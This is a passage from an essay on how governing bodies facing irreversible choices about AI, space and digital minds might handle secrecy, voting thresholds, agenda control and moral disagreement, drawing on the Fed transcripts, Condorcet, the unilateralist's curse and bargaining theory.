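In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage modelled how an audience can harm a negotiation. In his model, a negotiator acts for constituents who aren't sure she shares their interests and who know less than she does about which deals are possible. If they see her concede a point, they may not be able to tell whether she had to or whether she prefers the other side. A loyal negotiator who is being watched may therefore refuse a good compromise to prove her loyalty.

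Suppose a negotiator can secure a deal worth 10 to her constituents by making a concession. If she stands firm, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting the same deal and otherwise gets nothing, so their expected gain falls by 4. She cares equally about their gains and her own reputation, and conceding in public would damage her reputation by 6. That is more than 4, so she stands firm, and the talks may collapse. In private talks, constituents see only the final text and can't be sure which side gave way. If that halves the damage to 3, she concedes and secures the deal.

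Secrecy also lets a disloyal negotiator give way unnoticed. Malis and Smith (2021) model a related danger, in which a government grants a foreign power concessions in exchange for a diplomatic visit. In their model, such exchanges can occur when the bargaining is hidden, and they always benefit the foreign power. An AI company could similarly offer free computing power to a group member's institute in exchange for a favourable clause.

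Stasavage's result depends on negotiators having constituents whose opinion they care about and who know less than they do. This describes members sent by governments or companies well, but is a poor description of a retired judge with a single fixed term, although she may still care what her friends think. Posturing can arise even if constituents don't doubt their negotiator's loyalty. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, they are unsure how skilled their negotiator is, and negotiating in public leads less skilled negotiators to bargain more aggressively. These models show why posturing could happen, but don't measure how often it does.

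### The Federal Reserve transcripts

The best evidence from real meetings comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its rate-setting committee has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones.

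Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared what the 19 people then in office said in the four years before the discovery and the four years after. Software sorted their words into 40 topics. To measure dissent, the researchers started with 1,205 cases in which the economist Ellen Meade had noted from the transcripts whether a speaker disagreed with Greenspan's proposal. They identified which topics went with disagreement and used these to estimate each speaker's chance of dissenting.

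Hansen and colleagues compared meetings before and after the discovery, and also compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. The first comparison alone could mislead, because the economy changed too and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly. Publication should affect newcomers more, because they have more of a reputation to make. In the last column of this table, the newcomer has 20 years less experience at the Fed than the veteran, and the figures are percentages of the average before the discovery.

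| Measure | Change for all members | Newcomers' change relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited when reviewing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited when debating policy | +45% | +78% |
| Statements when debating policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions when debating policy | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | no clear change | +3.5% |

Members reviewed the economy from notes they had prepared over several weeks. In that part of the meeting, newcomers brought more data and raised topics their colleagues had not. In the policy debate, Greenspan spoke first and the others had to react. There, newcomers made a few long statements, covered fewer topics and asked far fewer questions. They did dissent less, but only by about three percentage points relative to veterans. An earlier study by Meade and Stasavage, which compared only averages, had found that members as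 a whole voiced less disagreement with the chairman after 1993.

Hansen and colleagues also found that newcomers gained influence over what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, went on to discuss. They conclude that the gain in preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. This is plausible, but influence over topics doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates. The transcripts also don't capture all of the persuasion, because Greenspan used to visit the Washington-based governors the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Leaving those governors out of the analysis strengthened the results, so the private visits probably don't explain them.

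The fall in questions should worry a small body most, since a group often learns what only one member knows by asking. The study suggests treating the two parts of a meeting differently. Members could publish their prepared papers under their own names, which rewards preparation, and then discuss them without attribution. Nobody has shown that this would keep all of the gain, and it might not, because the newcomers may have prepared partly to defend themselves in the discussion.

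### Rules between open and closed

A body has more options than opening or closing the door. *Design Processes*, which lists the choices open to designers of constituent assemblies, includes secrecy for debates and for votes, both while the assembly sits and afterwards. The main compromises each let outsiders check something different:

| Rule | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
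| Closed debate with published reasons | Whether the reasons support the decision | The real reasons may have been different |
| Unattributed minutes | Which objections came up and what answers they got | Nobody can see who argued for their own interests |
| Delayed transcripts | Who said what | The record may arrive too late to matter |
| Independent observers | Whether members are keeping to the rules | Outsiders have to trust the observer |
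| Open stages before and after closed drafting | The evidence, the draft and its public defence | Members can strike bargains in between |

Central banks have differed widely in how much they publish about their meetings. In 2014 the Federal Reserve released both minutes and transcripts, the Bank of England released only minutes, and the European Central Bank released neither.

Delaying publication protects members less than one might expect. The Fed's five-year delay was not enough to keep newcomers talking freely, presumably because they expected to still have careers when the record came out. Madison's notes came out after every delegate had died, which protected the delegates completely but was too late to help the ratifiers. The length of the delay should depend on how soon each decision becomes hard to reverse.

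An observer can act sooner, but only if someone other than the members appoints her and she has access to every meeting, including the private ones. She could keep the arguments confidential but publish a notice whenever the body broke its own rules. She would need access to the private meetings because, as *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* points out, committees work out many of the crucial decisions before the full assembly meets. Opening only the full assembly to the public would leave the committees' drafting hidden.

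### Who decides what stays secret

Pitseys objects to all such compromises if the negotiators control them. He accepts that publicity can make debate worse, and even that the Belgian parties could not have agreed without private and rather crude exchanges. But he doubts that closed debate is more reasonable overall. Four of the eight Belgian parties originally wanted the whole country to elect some members of parliament, but the negotiators never properly discussed the idea. They faced pressure to conform even in private, and one of them could end the discussion just by saying "twenty-seven", the number of seats the Flemish nationalists had just won.

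Information leaked so often that negotiators were given document copies with different spelling mistakes to help trace leaks. The public became suspicious but didn't have enough information to judge the negotiations.

His deeper argument is about equality. People reasonably disagree about what good deliberation is, and a group that meets in secret because this improves its debate has settled the question in its own favour. Asking the public to agree to the secrecy beforehand doesn't fully solve this, because outsiders can't check whether the group stays within the agreed limits. The group therefore owes them publicity even where it makes the debate worse.

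Pitseys is right that members shouldn't judge the case for their own secrecy, but that doesn't mean every conversation must be public. Outsiders could set limits on secrecy and appoint an observer to check that members keep to them. A complete record, published later, could let people check whether the observer had done her job. Pitseys allows that secrecy might be justified if it leaves other people's equal political rights intact. That condition would rule out selective secrecy, such as telling an AI company about a draft months before anyone else. It would also require publishing the record while people can still act on it, which is harder for some kinds of bodies than others.

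An advisory body can easily combine secrecy with publicity, because nobody has to follow its advice. It could take evidence in public, discuss it in private, and then publish its reasons, dissents and unattributed minutes. Its members would be free to change their minds, and readers could reject a weak argument regardless of who made it.

For a drafting body, the Italian arrangement is the best model, with some changes. Members would receive proposals in public, draft in private without recording provisional votes, and then defend the text in public. The body should publish minutes without names before the ratifiers vote, so that the ratifiers can see which alternatives it rejected and why. It should record the final vote by name. It could withhold transcripts for a few years if the ratifiers agreed.

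A deciding body has the weakest claim to secrecy. It needs an observer from its first meeting and a record of how each member voted on every binding decision, and it needs to publish full transcripts before any decision becomes irreversible. It might have to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, but a person outside the body should decide what to remove. This openness will probably make members speak from scripts and posture more, but the body should accept this. If it kept its transcripts closed for five years, it could make nothing permanent for at least that long, though members who found the wait too long could publish sooner.

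## Voting thresholds and vetoes

A body that publishes how each member voted also has to publish how many votes a motion needed. Requiring more votes makes the body less likely to adopt a harmful motion but more likely to reject a good one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is a better judge than one person. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If members' errors are independent and each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches certainty. The earlier example of 25 members judging a safety test relied on this theorem.

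For nine members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least five are right is

Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.73

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of nine. With 25 members the figure is 85 per cent, and with 101 it is 98 per cent. But if all nine rely on one adviser who is no better than they are, the figure stays at 60 per cent, as with the shared AI earlier.

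A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the sense the jury theorem needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, people who never influence one another may still make the same mistakes because they read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest, and each member is right 70 per cent of the time when it is sound but only 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading. Each member is then right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than about 80 per cent of the time, however many vote, because adding members corrects individual slips but not bad evidence.

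The theorem also implies that majority voting makes a group less reliable than a single member when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the nine members is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time, and a larger group would do worse. This matters for moral questions, if they have correct answers. A majority vote on slavery among Aristotle's contemporaries would have been less reliable than the opinion of one of them picked at random.

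### How many votes are enough

The table shows how the voting threshold affects decisions by the same nine members, assuming that each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and votes according to their own evidence.

| Votes needed | A harmful motion passes | A good motion fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 5 of 9 | 27% | 27% |
| 6 of 9 | 10% | 52% |
| 7 of 9 | 2.5% | 77% |
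| 9 of 9 | 0.03% | 99% |

The best row depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a motion is equally likely to be good or harmful before the vote, each vote for it multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Six votes to three give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Seven to two give 7.6 to 1, and nine to nil give 38 to 1.

If nine members are each right 60 per cent of the time, six votes are enough to adopt a motion when adopting a harmful one would be less than 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a good one. If it would be five times as bad, the body should require seven votes. If it would be 50 times as bad, as a permanent mistake might be, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, and the body needs better evidence before it votes.

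### When any member can act alone

Sometimes one member can act alone, whatever the rules say. If five members each hold a copy of a dangerous AI system, any of them could release it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if people in this position all care only about the common good but each acts on their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

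Suppose releasing the system would be harmful, and each of the five has an independent 10 per cent chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If any one of 25 members could release the system alone, the chance of a mistaken release would be 93 per cent. If a group of five agreed to act only by majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would fall to 0.9 per cent. Goodwill doesn't prevent the mistake when members can act alone, because the person who releases the system is the one who most overestimates the good it will do. The EA Forum gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example of this problem, and the use of geoengineering by a single country as a possible one.

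Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A member about to act alone can reason the same way. If a release was as likely to be good as harmful to begin with, and the other four have considered the question and held back, the odds are 729 to 1 that she has misjudged it. This is why *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calls it a mistake to think the curse affects every kind of agent. Someone who allowed for it properly would usually hold back. But she would have to know that the others had considered the question, and people who work in secret often don't know this.

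Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. A group could apply it by voting, talking before anyone acts, or adopting a norm of deferring to the others. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding this. People who published banned books, for example, acted alone. A body can meet much of this objection by limiting the principle to acts that can't be undone. It should also exempt any member who tells the independent observer that the body is breaking its own rules, since a duty to go along with the majority would otherwise protect the majority's misconduct.

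Giving each member a veto prevents the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member decides for the group, but it lets the most pessimistic member decide instead. If the release would be good and each of the five members independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing to see this, all five approve it only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), while a majority approves it 99 per cent of the time. With 25 members, a unanimity rule would let a good proposal through only 7 per cent of the time. The UN Security Council gives a veto to only five of its 15 members, which limits how many members can block a proposal by mistake but makes those five much more powerful than the others.

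### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

Members may also have conflicting interests, in which case a threshold protects them from each other's decisions as well as filtering out errors. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the votes would be about. She expects some harm from decisions that go against her, and she expects agreement to take time and bargaining. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm, which reaches zero at unanimity because she can then block anything, but it increases the time and bargaining. The best threshold minimizes the total of the two.

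A board of nine could look for the best threshold one vote at a time. Suppose that raising it from five votes to six reduces each member's expected harm by 10 units but adds 3 units of bargaining burden. Going from six to seven reduces harm by 6 units and adds 5 units of burden. Going from seven to eight reduces harm by 3 units but adds 12 units of burden, so the board should stop at seven.

Bargaining gets much harder as the voting threshold approaches unanimity, because members become irreplaceable. When five votes of nine are enough and one supporter asks too much, the others can seek another member's vote. Under unanimity, the group needs every member's consent, so each can demand nearly the whole benefit of the agreement in return for hers. Altruists might not hold out for money, but one who was sure that a clause on animal suffering mattered more than the rest of the charter could hold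 out for that clause just as stubbornly.

A rule at the other extreme lets any one person commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where anybody can order road repairs at public expense. Everyone has their own street mended because they pay only a small part of the bill, and the town spends far too much on roads. In their example, giving one commissioner sole power over repairs would cost the average taxpayer less. The dangerous system is also safer under one named person, with a 10 per cent chance of a harmful release, compared with 41 per cent if any of five people can release it.

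Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about a simple majority, remarking that 51 per cent doesn't seem much better than 49. But there is at least one reason to treat half as a minimum. If four votes out of nine could pass a motion, four members could adopt a ban and another four could repeal it at the same meeting.

Their account does not fully fit a group of altruists. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, treats the cost of reaching decisions as the only rational economic reason for accepting less than unanimity. That makes sense if people know their own interests and use a veto only to protect them. But altruists who disagree about what is good for everyone can veto by mistake, so unanimity would block good proposals even if bargaining cost nothing.

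The other, more serious weakness is that unanimity protects only people who have a vote, so a high threshold within the body can't replace the consent of people outside it. A board of nine could agree unanimously to give itself the energy of the sun, and the other eight billion people would have no protection.

Their account adds to the case for agreeing on a process early, so a body should fix its thresholds before anyone drafts a motion. But they don't expect fair rules where one permanent coalition already dominates. They also recommend stricter rules for decisions that could do a person more damage, such as taking away property. Their example is a zoning board that may need nearly all the neighbours' consent before it changes how an owner can use a plot.

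### Voting against your own evidence

The calculations so far assume that members vote for whatever their own evidence favours. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that sensible people might not do so under a unanimity rule. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict, since otherwise the defendant escapes conviction whatever she does. She should therefore consider what she could infer about the defendant's guilt if all the others had voted to convict.

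Vera sits on the board of nine, which now requires unanimity, and her evidence suggests that a motion is harmful. Her vote matters only if all eight colleagues vote for the motion. If they followed their own evidence, the odds that the motion is good are 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, even after she counts her evidence against it. So she votes for it. But her colleagues can reason the same way. If everybody always voted yes, she would learn nothing from their votes and would do better to trust her own evidence.

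In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, members sometimes vote against their own evidence, at a rate that no member could gain by changing alone. If Vera and her colleagues think adopting a harmful motion is as bad as rejecting a good one, each member whose evidence is against the motion will still vote for it about 78 per cent of the time. The board then adopts a harmful motion 27 per cent of the time, the same as under a simple majority, but rejects a good one 57 per cent of the time instead of 27. Enlarging the group doesn't help, since a harmful motion passes 21 per cent of the time with three members and the figure approaches 30 per cent as the group grows.

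This undermines the usual argument for unanimous juries, which is that fewer wrongful convictions are worth some loss of accuracy. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* begins with the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, but in the model a stricter rule can sometimes produce more wrongful convictions. The size of the problem depends on how cautious the members are. If the nine thought adopting a harmful motion was four times as bad as rejecting a good one, they would pass a harmful motion less than 1 per cent of the time, but they would pass a good one only 5 per cent of the time.

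Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether real people vote this way, using groups of three and six. As predicted, many participants voted to convict against their own evidence under unanimity. But contrary to the prediction, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The experimenters could explain both results by allowing for people's errors. Under unanimity, one stray vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction, and people in real groups sometimes cast one.

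Discussion affects a group's decisions more than the voting rule does. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with shared interests and groups with conflicting ones. When participants couldn't talk, the rules produced clearly different results, much as theory predicts. When they could talk, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. This makes sense, because Vera has to guess at her colleagues' evidence only if they haven't shared it with her.

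That result is reassuring, but talking was easy in the laboratory. If discussion takes up scarce time, members may stop once they have the votes they need, and then the threshold matters again. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can either vote or keep gathering information. In the model, stricter rules led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and impatient members did more damage under majority rule. On a board of nine, five members who want to go home can end an inquiry if five votes are enough, but they have to convince two others if the board needs seven. However, Feddersen said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought. Taken together, this work favours a supermajority over unanimity, with a discussion of the evidence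 before every vote.

### Majorities that contradict each other

A body that publishes its reasons must also vote on them, or at least agree on them, and this can go wrong even if every member is perfectly logical. Suppose three members have agreed to license a new kind of digital mind if and only if it can't suffer and its owners can't copy it without permission.

| | It can't suffer | Owners can't copy it | License it |
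|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The body holds, by two votes to one, that the mind can't suffer, that owners can't copy it, and that it shouldn't have a licence. An applicant who read this would reasonably think the members had made a mistake, but none of them had.

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent opinions from the members, count all members equally, and settle each statement solely by members' opinions on it, using the same rule for every statement. When the statements are linked as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers.

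The body therefore has to choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. If it votes only on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, it licenses the mind for reasons it can publish, although two of its three members oppose the licence. Ben could then block the licence by pretending to believe that the mind can suffer. If the body votes only on the conclusion, it refuses the licence without an agreed reason.

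The body could also require more than two thirds of the votes for each statement, which means seven votes in a group of nine. Any three groups of seven share at least one member, so three statements that can't all be true could pass only if someone voted for all three, which a logical person can't do. This rules out such contradictions, but the body may end up accepting neither a statement nor its opposite. That seems acceptable for a step that nobody can undo, which the body should take only if every premise passes as well as the conclusion. For everyday business, voting on the premises is better, because later members can see which one to re-examine if new evidence comes in.

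### Control of the agenda

Whoever decides what the members vote on, and in what order, may have more power than any voter. Suppose nine members, split into three equal groups, must choose whether to auction the resources of space, divide them equally, or wait.

- Three members prefer the auction to division, and division to waiting.
- Three prefer division to waiting, and waiting to the auction.
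- Three prefer waiting to the auction, and the auction to division.

The auction beats division by six votes to three, division beats waiting by six to three, and waiting beats the auction by six to three. A chair who takes the options two at a time can get any result she wants by saving her preferred option for the second vote. If she wants the auction, she starts with division against waiting. Division wins, then loses to the auction. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles like this are usual when a policy can vary in several respects at once. A chair who knew what the members wanted could usually lead them by a series of majority votes to almost any outcome, provided they voted sincerely each time.

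A chair can also take advantage of a bad default. If every limit on AI training is about to expire, and most members want a ten-year extension, a chair who wants as little regulation as possible can offer only a one-year extension. The members will accept it because the alternative is no limits at all. Or she can keep a motion off the agenda so that nobody votes on it.

Members can limit these powers by letting any three of them put an option on the ballot, and by publishing all the options before anyone sets the order. They could then rank every option on one ballot and let a rule fixed beforehand pick the winner. The rule would still need a way to break cycles, and none is neutral, but nobody could choose one to suit the result. A threshold of seven out of nine would prevent the cycle, since none of the three policies could get seven votes against another. The body would then keep its existing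 policy, so power would pass from the chair to whoever had set that default.

### Grading thresholds by what can be undone

Buchanan and Tullock grade thresholds by the damage a decision could do. A body making choices about lock-in should also grade them by whether anyone could repair the damage. A body of 25 might use a scale like this:

| Kind of step | Votes needed | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
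| Reversible, such as a temporary ban on launches | 13 | Expires after six months unless the body renews it |
| Costly to reverse, such as a ten-year licence | 17 | A month between publishing the motion and voting |
| Irreversible in practice, such as settling another star system | 20, in two votes a month apart | Approval from outside the body |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but 20 votes is a demanding requirement. If each of the 25 members has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising that an irreversible step is good, the step gets at least 20 votes on a single ballot 97 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent, it gets them only 3 per cent of the time. A high threshold is therefore workable only if the body has first done the work that makes its members likely to be right.

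The body should classify a motion by its effects. Repealing a ban on interstellar launches belongs in the strictest class, even though it looks like a return to normal, because ships could leave the next day. Any nine members should be able to move a motion up a class, since 13 members who wanted an easier vote could otherwise call their motion reversible. Changing a threshold should take as many votes as the threshold itself, or 13 members could abolish the requirement for 20.

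The main objection to high thresholds is that they protect the status quo, which may be doing permanent damage. As Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a group that fails to act together leaves in place a harm it could have removed. If 20 votes are necessary, six members can block a decision, and those six may be the ones who benefit from the status quo. A company claiming asteroids, for example, doesn't need to win a vote if its friends can keep the group deadlocked until it has claimed them.

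The scale works when a temporary measure would do, since 13 members can stop the launches for six months while they look for the other seven votes. But it offers no good solution when waiting and acting are both irreversible. Suppose a state is about to build an AI system that nobody will be able to control, and the only way to stop it is to give one authority permanent power over the world's computers. Fourteen members are in favour and 11 are against. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, the calculation of odds favours a simple majority. But people who want to act will nearly always say that delay would be fatal. A rule that let 13 members declare an emergency and lower the threshold would therefore offer no protection, while requiring 20 votes to declare one would bring back the deadlock.

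Part of the solution is to give someone outside the body the power to declare an emergency and lower the threshold, but only for the least permanent measure that would work. The body can also decide in advance what happens during a deadlock. For example, it could suspend every irreversible project until 20 members agree to let it proceed. That default would suit space settlement, if Christiano is right that each year of waiting loses only about a billionth of the future's value. It would be much worse for a new medical treatment, because people would die during the delay.

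## Decisions when members hold different moral views

A five-to-four vote shows which side is larger but not how much either side cares. This matters little when members share a goal and disagree about the facts, because voting still filters out some of their mistakes. But when they disagree about what is valuable, a majority can impose what the minority considers an atrocity for the sake of an outcome the majority only mildly prefers.

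Suppose a board of nine controls a fund from the first mining in space. Five members want to spend it on people who are poor today, three on digital minds, and one on wild animals. Option X spends everything on the poor, and option Y spends everything on digital minds. Option Z pays for the best projects for each of those two groups and a few for animals. Each camp scores the options out of 10, where 0 means no better than leaving the fund unspent.

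| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp of five | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Camp of three | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Camp of one | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In a majority vote, the five would pick X. If the group chose Z instead, the five would lose 2 points on their scale, while the three would gain 7 on theirs and the lone member would gain 3 on hers. A unanimity rule would block X, but it would also let any camp hold out for more than Z gives it.

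### One person's doubts and nine people's disagreement

Most methods for making decisions when members hold different moral views come from work on a different problem, moral uncertainty, in which one person is unsure which moral view is correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40 per cent chance to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 per cent to a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts both, and 20 per cent to one that absolutely forbids eating pork.

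If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. The curry seems the sensible choice even though it is the least likely to be permissible, at 30 per cent. Choosing it wrongly would lose her only a little pleasure, whereas choosing the pie wrongly would mean she had needlessly helped to kill a pig.

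Some of this applies to a board. A board should weigh the strength of an objection as well as the number of people who make it, and the best choice may be one that hardly anybody ranks first. But Kira's 40 per cent is her estimate of how likely a view is to be true, whereas five seats out of nine reflect only who was appointed. Weighting camps by their seats treats the members as equals, but it doesn't mean the largest camp is the most likely to be right.

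Real members can also lie about their scores, which isn't possible when all the views are in Kira's head. If the members fail to agree, there will be some default outcome, and some of them may like it. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) notes that moral uncertainty has no equivalent to this default. Members will also have their own moral doubts, so each should settle on scores that reflect those doubts before the bargaining starts.

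### Expected moral value

The best-known method is to multiply each view's score for an option by the view's weight, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. If each view's weight is its share of the nine seats, X gets (5 × 10 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/9 = 6, Y gets 4 and Z gets about 7.6, so the board should choose Z.

The sum is valid only if a point means the same to every camp. If a point from the five were worth more than 2.4 points from anyone else, X would win. There is no widely accepted way to set this exchange rate. Newberry and Ord ask how one could compare the wrongness of eating pork on a view that absolutely forbids it with its wrongness on a view that weighs gains and losses in welfare.

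One remedy is to rescale each view's scores so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Among real people, this can give one person far too much influence. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling them this way. In its example, a man called Bob gives one option the top score and every other option the bottom score. Because his scores hardly vary, the rescaling stretches them. With a million options, the gap between Bob's favourite and the rest becomes about 1,000 standard deviations, compared with about 3.5 between the best and worst options for someone who spreads their scores evenly. Bob could outweigh nearly 290 such people. With enough options he could outweigh billions, and anyone who understood the rule could copy him.

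Without an adjustment, a view that implies enormous stakes can dominate the total. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion per person, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to them in case she is wrong. Philosophers call this fanaticism, though they disagree about whether it is a mistake. It would be a serious practical problem on a board, because one member could control every decision by reporting a large enough number.

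### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person unsure which moral view is right could imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord have this parliament use proportional-chances voting, in which an option with a third of the votes has a one in three chance of winning.

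If the board used this rule and everyone voted for their first choice, X would have a 5/9 chance of winning, Y 3/9 and Z 1/9. The average result for the five would be

(5 × 10 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 8)/9 ≈ 6.8

The three would average 4.8 and the lone member 1.3. All of them would do better with Z for certain, which gives them 8, 8 and 4, so they have a reason to agree on it before the draw. Under majority rule the five had no such reason, because they could choose X.

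The agreement has to be binding, though. If the other four vote for Z as promised while the five go back to X, the five average 9.1, more than the 8 they get by keeping their word. The board would need to let members sign a joint commitment that lapses if any camp withdraws, and to hold the vote openly.

Proportional-chances voting needs no common scale, and no view can win extra delegates by claiming higher stakes. Its weakness is that the lottery may pick an option that almost everybody opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this in the imaginary parliament by having the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would realize this, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge, and the five would then stop making concessions.

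A group of people would therefore have to run the lottery when talks failed, and accept the result. That might be tolerable for deciding which of several projects gets money first, but it would be reckless for anything irreversible. Members can also use even the possibility of a lottery to blackmail the others, as in the earlier example where 1 per cent of a parliament wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Before any such vote, the group would have to remove from the ballot any option its mandate forbids.

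### Nash bargaining

Bargaining theory offers a way to find a compromise without a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt a formula by the mathematician John Nash. It needs each camp's scores *u*, its share of the weight *p*, and a "disagreement point" *d*, which is what the camp gets if the talks fail. The camps choose the option with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)^*p*₃

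Each bracket is a camp's gain from reaching an agreement. An option that leaves any camp worse off than failure is out of the running. If failure means an unspent fund, every *d* is 0, and the product for Z is

8^(5/9) × 8^(3/9) × 4^(1/9) ≈ 7.4

X gets 3.6 and Y gets 2.2. Doubling one camp's scores would multiply all three products by the same number, so the winner wouldn't change, and the camps don't need a common scale. Multiplying gains instead of adding them also works against options that leave any camp with very little.

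The result depends on how many questions the camps settle at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is torn equally between two moral views. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to preventing human extinction or to homeless people. On one view, where the money goes matters most, and on the other, the killing does. If she applies the formula to each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each, which gives an expected score of 0 on both views, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she treats the choices as a package, she can let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 on both views.

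So a body should bargain over related clauses together, which is another reason to allow a single final vote on a declared compromise. But it can't bundle everything. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with their parliament. Separate votes can lead to a series of decisions that is worse than some other series according to every view, but a single vote on all future choices would be too complicated to hold. A charter's chapter on space is probably about the right size for a package.

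In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected moral value. Their published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls the comparison an open question. Both assessments concern one person's moral uncertainty. In a group, bargaining has the advantage that nobody has to accept a colleague's claim about how much a point is worth, but it also has a disadvantage that matters less when one person decides alone.

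### When a camp can threaten the others

That disadvantage is the disagreement point. One person can choose any disagreement point that gives sensible answers, but a group's depends on what each camp could do if the talks failed. The table shows the Nash product for four possibilities. A dash marks an option that would leave some camp worse off than if the talks failed.

| If the talks fail | X | Y | Z | Result |
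|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund stays unspent | 3.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | Z |
| The board draws lots by first choices | – | – | 1.8 | Z |
| The five vote for X | 0 | – | – | X |
| The three carry out a threat | 22.7 | 46.7 | 45.2 | Y |

(Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow weighted lotteries between options. These would change only the second row, to Z with about a 2 per cent chance of X.)

Under simple majority rule, the five can end the talks and pass X without threatening anyone, so they have no reason to discuss anything else. If a motion needs seven votes, X and Y both fail and the fund stays unspent, which makes Z attractive to everyone. Besides filtering out errors, a high threshold therefore protects minorities by changing what happens when they say no.

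In the last row, the three control the only factory that makes a vital medicine and threaten to close it unless they get their way. The other camps score closure at −100, while the three, who think little matters except digital minds, score it at 0. The others now gain so much from any agreement that the difference between Y and Z hardly affects their part of the product, but the three still gain noticeably more from Y. The threat changes the result even though nobody carries it out, and threatening any outcome the others score below about −53 would also change it.

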